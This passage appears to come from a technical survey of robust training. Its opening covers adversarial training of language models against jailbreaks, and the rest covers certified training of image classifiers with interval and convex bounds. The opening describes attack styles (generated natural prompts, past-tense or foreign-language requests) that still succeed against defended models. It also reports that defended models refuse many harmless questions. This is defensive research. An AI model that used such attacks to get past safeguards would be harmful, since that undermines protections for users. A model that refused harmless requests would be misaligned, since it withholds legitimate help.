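Adding this to CAPO on Mistral-7B cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44% to 21%, and adding it to CAT cut the rate from 10% to under 6%. Nothing else about the training changed, and it took a comparable amount of compute. This is good evidence that efficient training did not require averaging over prompts. However, one version of Llama3-8B that resisted every attack answered only 65% of simple harmless questions.

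MixAT did much worse in a later test. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmful requests and added an attack in which a different type of language model writes natural-sounding prompts that fit a given harmful answer. For Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests when the model was trained with CAT and on 77% when it was trained with a version of MixAT that included text search. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 93% and 75%. The requests and the judge also differed from those in the earlier test, but the new attack accounts for nearly all the successes.

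Hu and colleagues argue that searching better within a ball of small perturbations cannot fix these failures, because they come from ordinary prompts that the training data do not cover, such as requests in the past tense or in another language. Their own method generates many natural prompts for each harmful answer and then applies embedding changes to them. It limits the number of search steps but not the size of the changes. With this method, at least one attack still succeeded on 36% of requests for Llama3-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-14B. Without the embedding changes, the figure for Llama3-8B was 88%.

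These results probably make the method look better than it is, because its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the strongest attack in the test. The models also complied with only 46% of harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 66% and 75% before training.

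## Loose bounds in training networks with proven robustness

A proof of robustness shows that a classifier gives the right answer on every image in a given set, usually the $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a test image. Although the ball may be an imperfect stand-in for security, the proof covers every attack inside it, including ones nobody has invented.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is robust on the ball if the lowest margin there is positive. Finding that lowest margin exactly is NP-hard, so most methods compute a lower bound on it. Such a bound is sound, meaning that it never makes a network look safer than it is. A positive bound proves that the classifier is robust on the ball, but a classifier with a negative bound may still be robust.

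### Intervals by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of any method that gives a sound bound. It replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and IBP does the same to both ends of each range.

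Consider a network with two inputs that can each vary between −1 and 1, and one hidden layer with two units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad m = 3.5-h_1-h_2,$$

where $m$ is the margin. Both sums inside the brackets lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least $3.5-4=-0.5$, which proves nothing.

In fact the network is robust. $h_1$ can reach 2 only if $x_2=1$, and $h_2$ only if $x_2=-1$. $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 2, so the true lowest margin is 1.5. IBP uses a separate worst-case input for each unit, just as the rectangular planning method used a different wind for each of the drone's flights.

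Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. They use convex relaxations, which replace the bent graph of the ReLU with a convex region that contains it. A relaxation called DeepZ uses the region between two parallel lines. For a sum $v$ between −2 and 2,

$$\tfrac12 v \;\le\; \max(0,v) \;\le\; \tfrac12 v+1.$$

Adding the upper lines for $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancels $x_2$ and gives $h_1+h_2\le x_1+2\le 3$. The margin is then at least 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

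Branch and bound splits the problem into cases according to whether each sum is positive or negative. The example has four cases. The network is linear in each, so solving all four gives the exact answer, 1.5. But the number of cases can double with every hidden unit.

### Training a network to be provable

Certified training puts a bound of this kind into the training loss. Adversarial training uses the loss on a picture that an actual attack produced, which can be too low because a worse picture may exist. The loss calculated from IBP's limits can only be too high:

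$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

If both hidden units multiply $x_2$ by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, IBP's lower limit on the margin becomes $1.5-2w$, so training on the upper bound can improve the limit by reducing $w$. Reducing $w$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit from −0.5 to 0.5, which lets IBP prove robustness, but the true lowest margin is 1.5 in both cases. Training has made the network easier to verify without making it more robust. It has also made the network depend less on $x_2$, an input that may have helped it classify ordinary pictures.

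Without training for provable robustness, proofs usually fail. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) examined an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The network classified 73% of test images correctly under a standard set of attacks, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the 500 images tried.

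### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Tighter bounds should train better networks, since the network needs less distortion before a proof succeeds. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter one can be certified on at least as large a share of pictures as the best network for the looser one. A perfect optimizer would therefore do at least as well with the tighter relaxation.

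Their experiments showed the opposite. The table shows results for a small convolutional network on MNIST with a radius of 0.3. Tightness reflects how many digits each method certifies on an ordinary network as the radius grows, so a higher value means tighter bounds. The certified share is for networks trained and checked with the same method.

| Method | Tightness | Certified after training | Loss free of jumps | Low sensitivity |
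|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

IBP, the method with the loosest bounds, came first in five of six comparisons across four datasets. In the other, CROWN-IBP (R), which uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the last layer, beat it by 41.1% to 40.4%.

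hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it would certify at least 86.8% of digits on the network that IBP trained. A better network for hBox therefore existed, but training with hBox failed to find it, so its weaker result came from the optimization rather than the bound.

### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, meaning that the loss can jump suddenly as the weights change. hBox gives a unit only a range of possible outputs while the unit's input sum could have either sign, but treats the unit exactly once the sum can no longer be negative. For example, two identical units $\max(0,x+w)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, always have a difference of zero. For $w$ between −1 and 1, hBox's lower limit on that difference is $-(1+w)$, which approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1, then jumps to 0 at $w=1$.

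Increasing $w$ to 1 would raise hBox's lower bound to 0, but just below 1 the gradient points toward smaller $w$. Following it down to $w=-1$ also brings the bound to 0, but only by switching both units off. Unlike hBox's bound, IBP's has no jump, because it stays at −2 when $w$ is above 1. Although hBox's bound is never worse than IBP's here, it is harder to optimize.

The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. If a unit's sum lies between $l$ and $u$, DeepZ's lines have slope $u/(u-l)$, a fraction that depends on the weights. Each further layer nests these fractions, and the result can have many dips where gradient descent gets stuck. By the formula Jovanović and colleagues derive, shifting the first layer's weights in a network with five layers of 100 units can produce polynomials of degree up to 5.4 billion, compared with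 degree 1 for IBP. The larger figure is a worst case, so real losses may be much simpler.

Five methods and two yes-or-no properties are weak evidence, since other explanations could fit the same table. In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every range by 2 at each end before each ReLU, which gave a certified share of 73.4%. They then widened the ranges by varying amounts of up to 2, which is strictly tighter than the uniform widening but introduces jumps. The share rose to 78.3% with few jumps but fell to 24.9% when the jumps were 300 times as dense. Tightness therefore helps, but enough jumps can outweigh its benefit. The researchers also tried to repair the tighter relaxations directly, but none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

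### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and dips are the problem, removing them should let tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\varepsilon)\big].$$

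The average turns a jump into a slope and flattens narrow dips. If $\sigma$ is too small, the dips remain, and if it is too large, the real minimum disappears as well.

Their first method, PGPE, estimates the slope of the smoothed loss by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly altered weights. The table gives certified accuracy for a small network, measured with the same branch-and-bound verifier in every case.

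| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN overtook IBP in all four settings, though only slightly at the larger radii, where IBP with ordinary training still did best. IBP got worse with smoothing, probably because PGPE's gradient estimates are crude. PGPE also started from an adversarially trained network, so both the smoothing and the starting point differed from ordinary training.

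A second method, RGS, averages the gradients at a few altered settings of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. It otherwise used the same settings as ordinary training, so the effect of smoothing is easier to isolate. On a larger network for CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, RGS raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, while IBP reached 45.36%. These results support the account of Jovanović and colleagues, although Balauca and colleagues say that other causes may remain. CROWN still requires too much computation for the usual seven-layer network, so smoothing has not displaced IBP there.

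Which bound is tighter can also depend on the network. In the two-input example, DeepZ's lower lines allow $h_1+h_2$ to be as low as −1, while IBP correctly puts the minimum at 0. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in sequence models trained with IBP. On two versions of the Mamba model, CROWN-IBP certified 9% of inputs, while plain IBP certified 46% and 51%.

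### Unsound training, sound proofs

Networks trained with IBP are less accurate on unaltered pictures. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, reduced this loss by giving up soundness during training. Their method, SABR, runs an attack, draws a small box around the picture it finds, and applies IBP to that box alone. In the two-input example, suppose the attack finds the point $(1,0)$ and the box is half as wide as the full square. The box then covers $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from −0.5 to 0.5. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin in this box, which is closer to the true value of 1.5 than the −0.5 it gives for the whole square.

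The value SABR computes from the small box does not guarantee robustness across the whole ball, because a worse input could lie outside the box. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the box was 5% as wide as the ball in each of 3,072 dimensions, so the fraction of the ball's volume it covered has almost 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. Yet SABR reached 62.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, compared with 52.9% for IBP, and 79.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 66.8%.

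De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, obtained similar results with an even simpler loss, MTL-IBP:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

They also found that the most accurate estimate of the worst-case loss did not always train the best network. At a radius of 2/255, the best balance of accuracy and robustness came from a loss that overestimated the worst case, while at 8/255 it came from one that underestimated it.

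The guarantees remain valid because they don't depend on the training loss. After training, researchers fix the weights and run a sound verifier on the whole ball around each test image. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which the verifier completes a proof, so an image counts as a failure if the verifier runs out of time. A poor training loss can reduce the number of proofs but can't make a proof false. Researchers could therefore choose a loss that was easy to optimize without weakening the property that the verifier proves.

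Fairness researchers also train on a smooth substitute and count real decisions separately, but their count takes little compute. Verifying robustness can take impractically long, so the training loss has to keep some IBP to produce a network on which verification finishes. The strength of the verifier matters too. As Müller and colleagues shrank SABR's boxes, the share of images that IBP could certify soon collapsed, while the share that a branch-and-bound verifier could certify rose at first.

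### Results from 2026

The newest methods add a training signal that is even further from a sound bound. They train a "student" network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" whose robustness is almost impossible to prove. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the student to give an attacked picture the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and adds an IBP term. The table shows the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10.

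| Training method | Unaltered, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unaltered, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At the smaller radius, unsound training gained about nine percentage points of certified accuracy over IBP. At the larger radius, it gained almost nothing, and SortNet, a specialized design, had a higher certified accuracy than all five methods, at 40.39%.

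Making a network provable also lowers its accuracy substantially at the larger radius. AD-CERT's teacher was correct on 73.55% of unaltered pictures and 41.99% under attack, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The student was about 20 points less accurate on unaltered pictures, but its true robustness is known to within one percentage point. It lies between the 35.84% of pictures with a proof and the 36.69% on which the attacks failed.

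Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, question how much of the progress is real. They tuned four methods with the same search procedure and compared the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy mattered more, but SABR and MTL-IBP kept a clear lead at 2/255.

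Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen's team tuned the methods on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse in every comparison. Each proof still holds for its own image, but the share of new images a verifier could certify is probably lower than the published figures.
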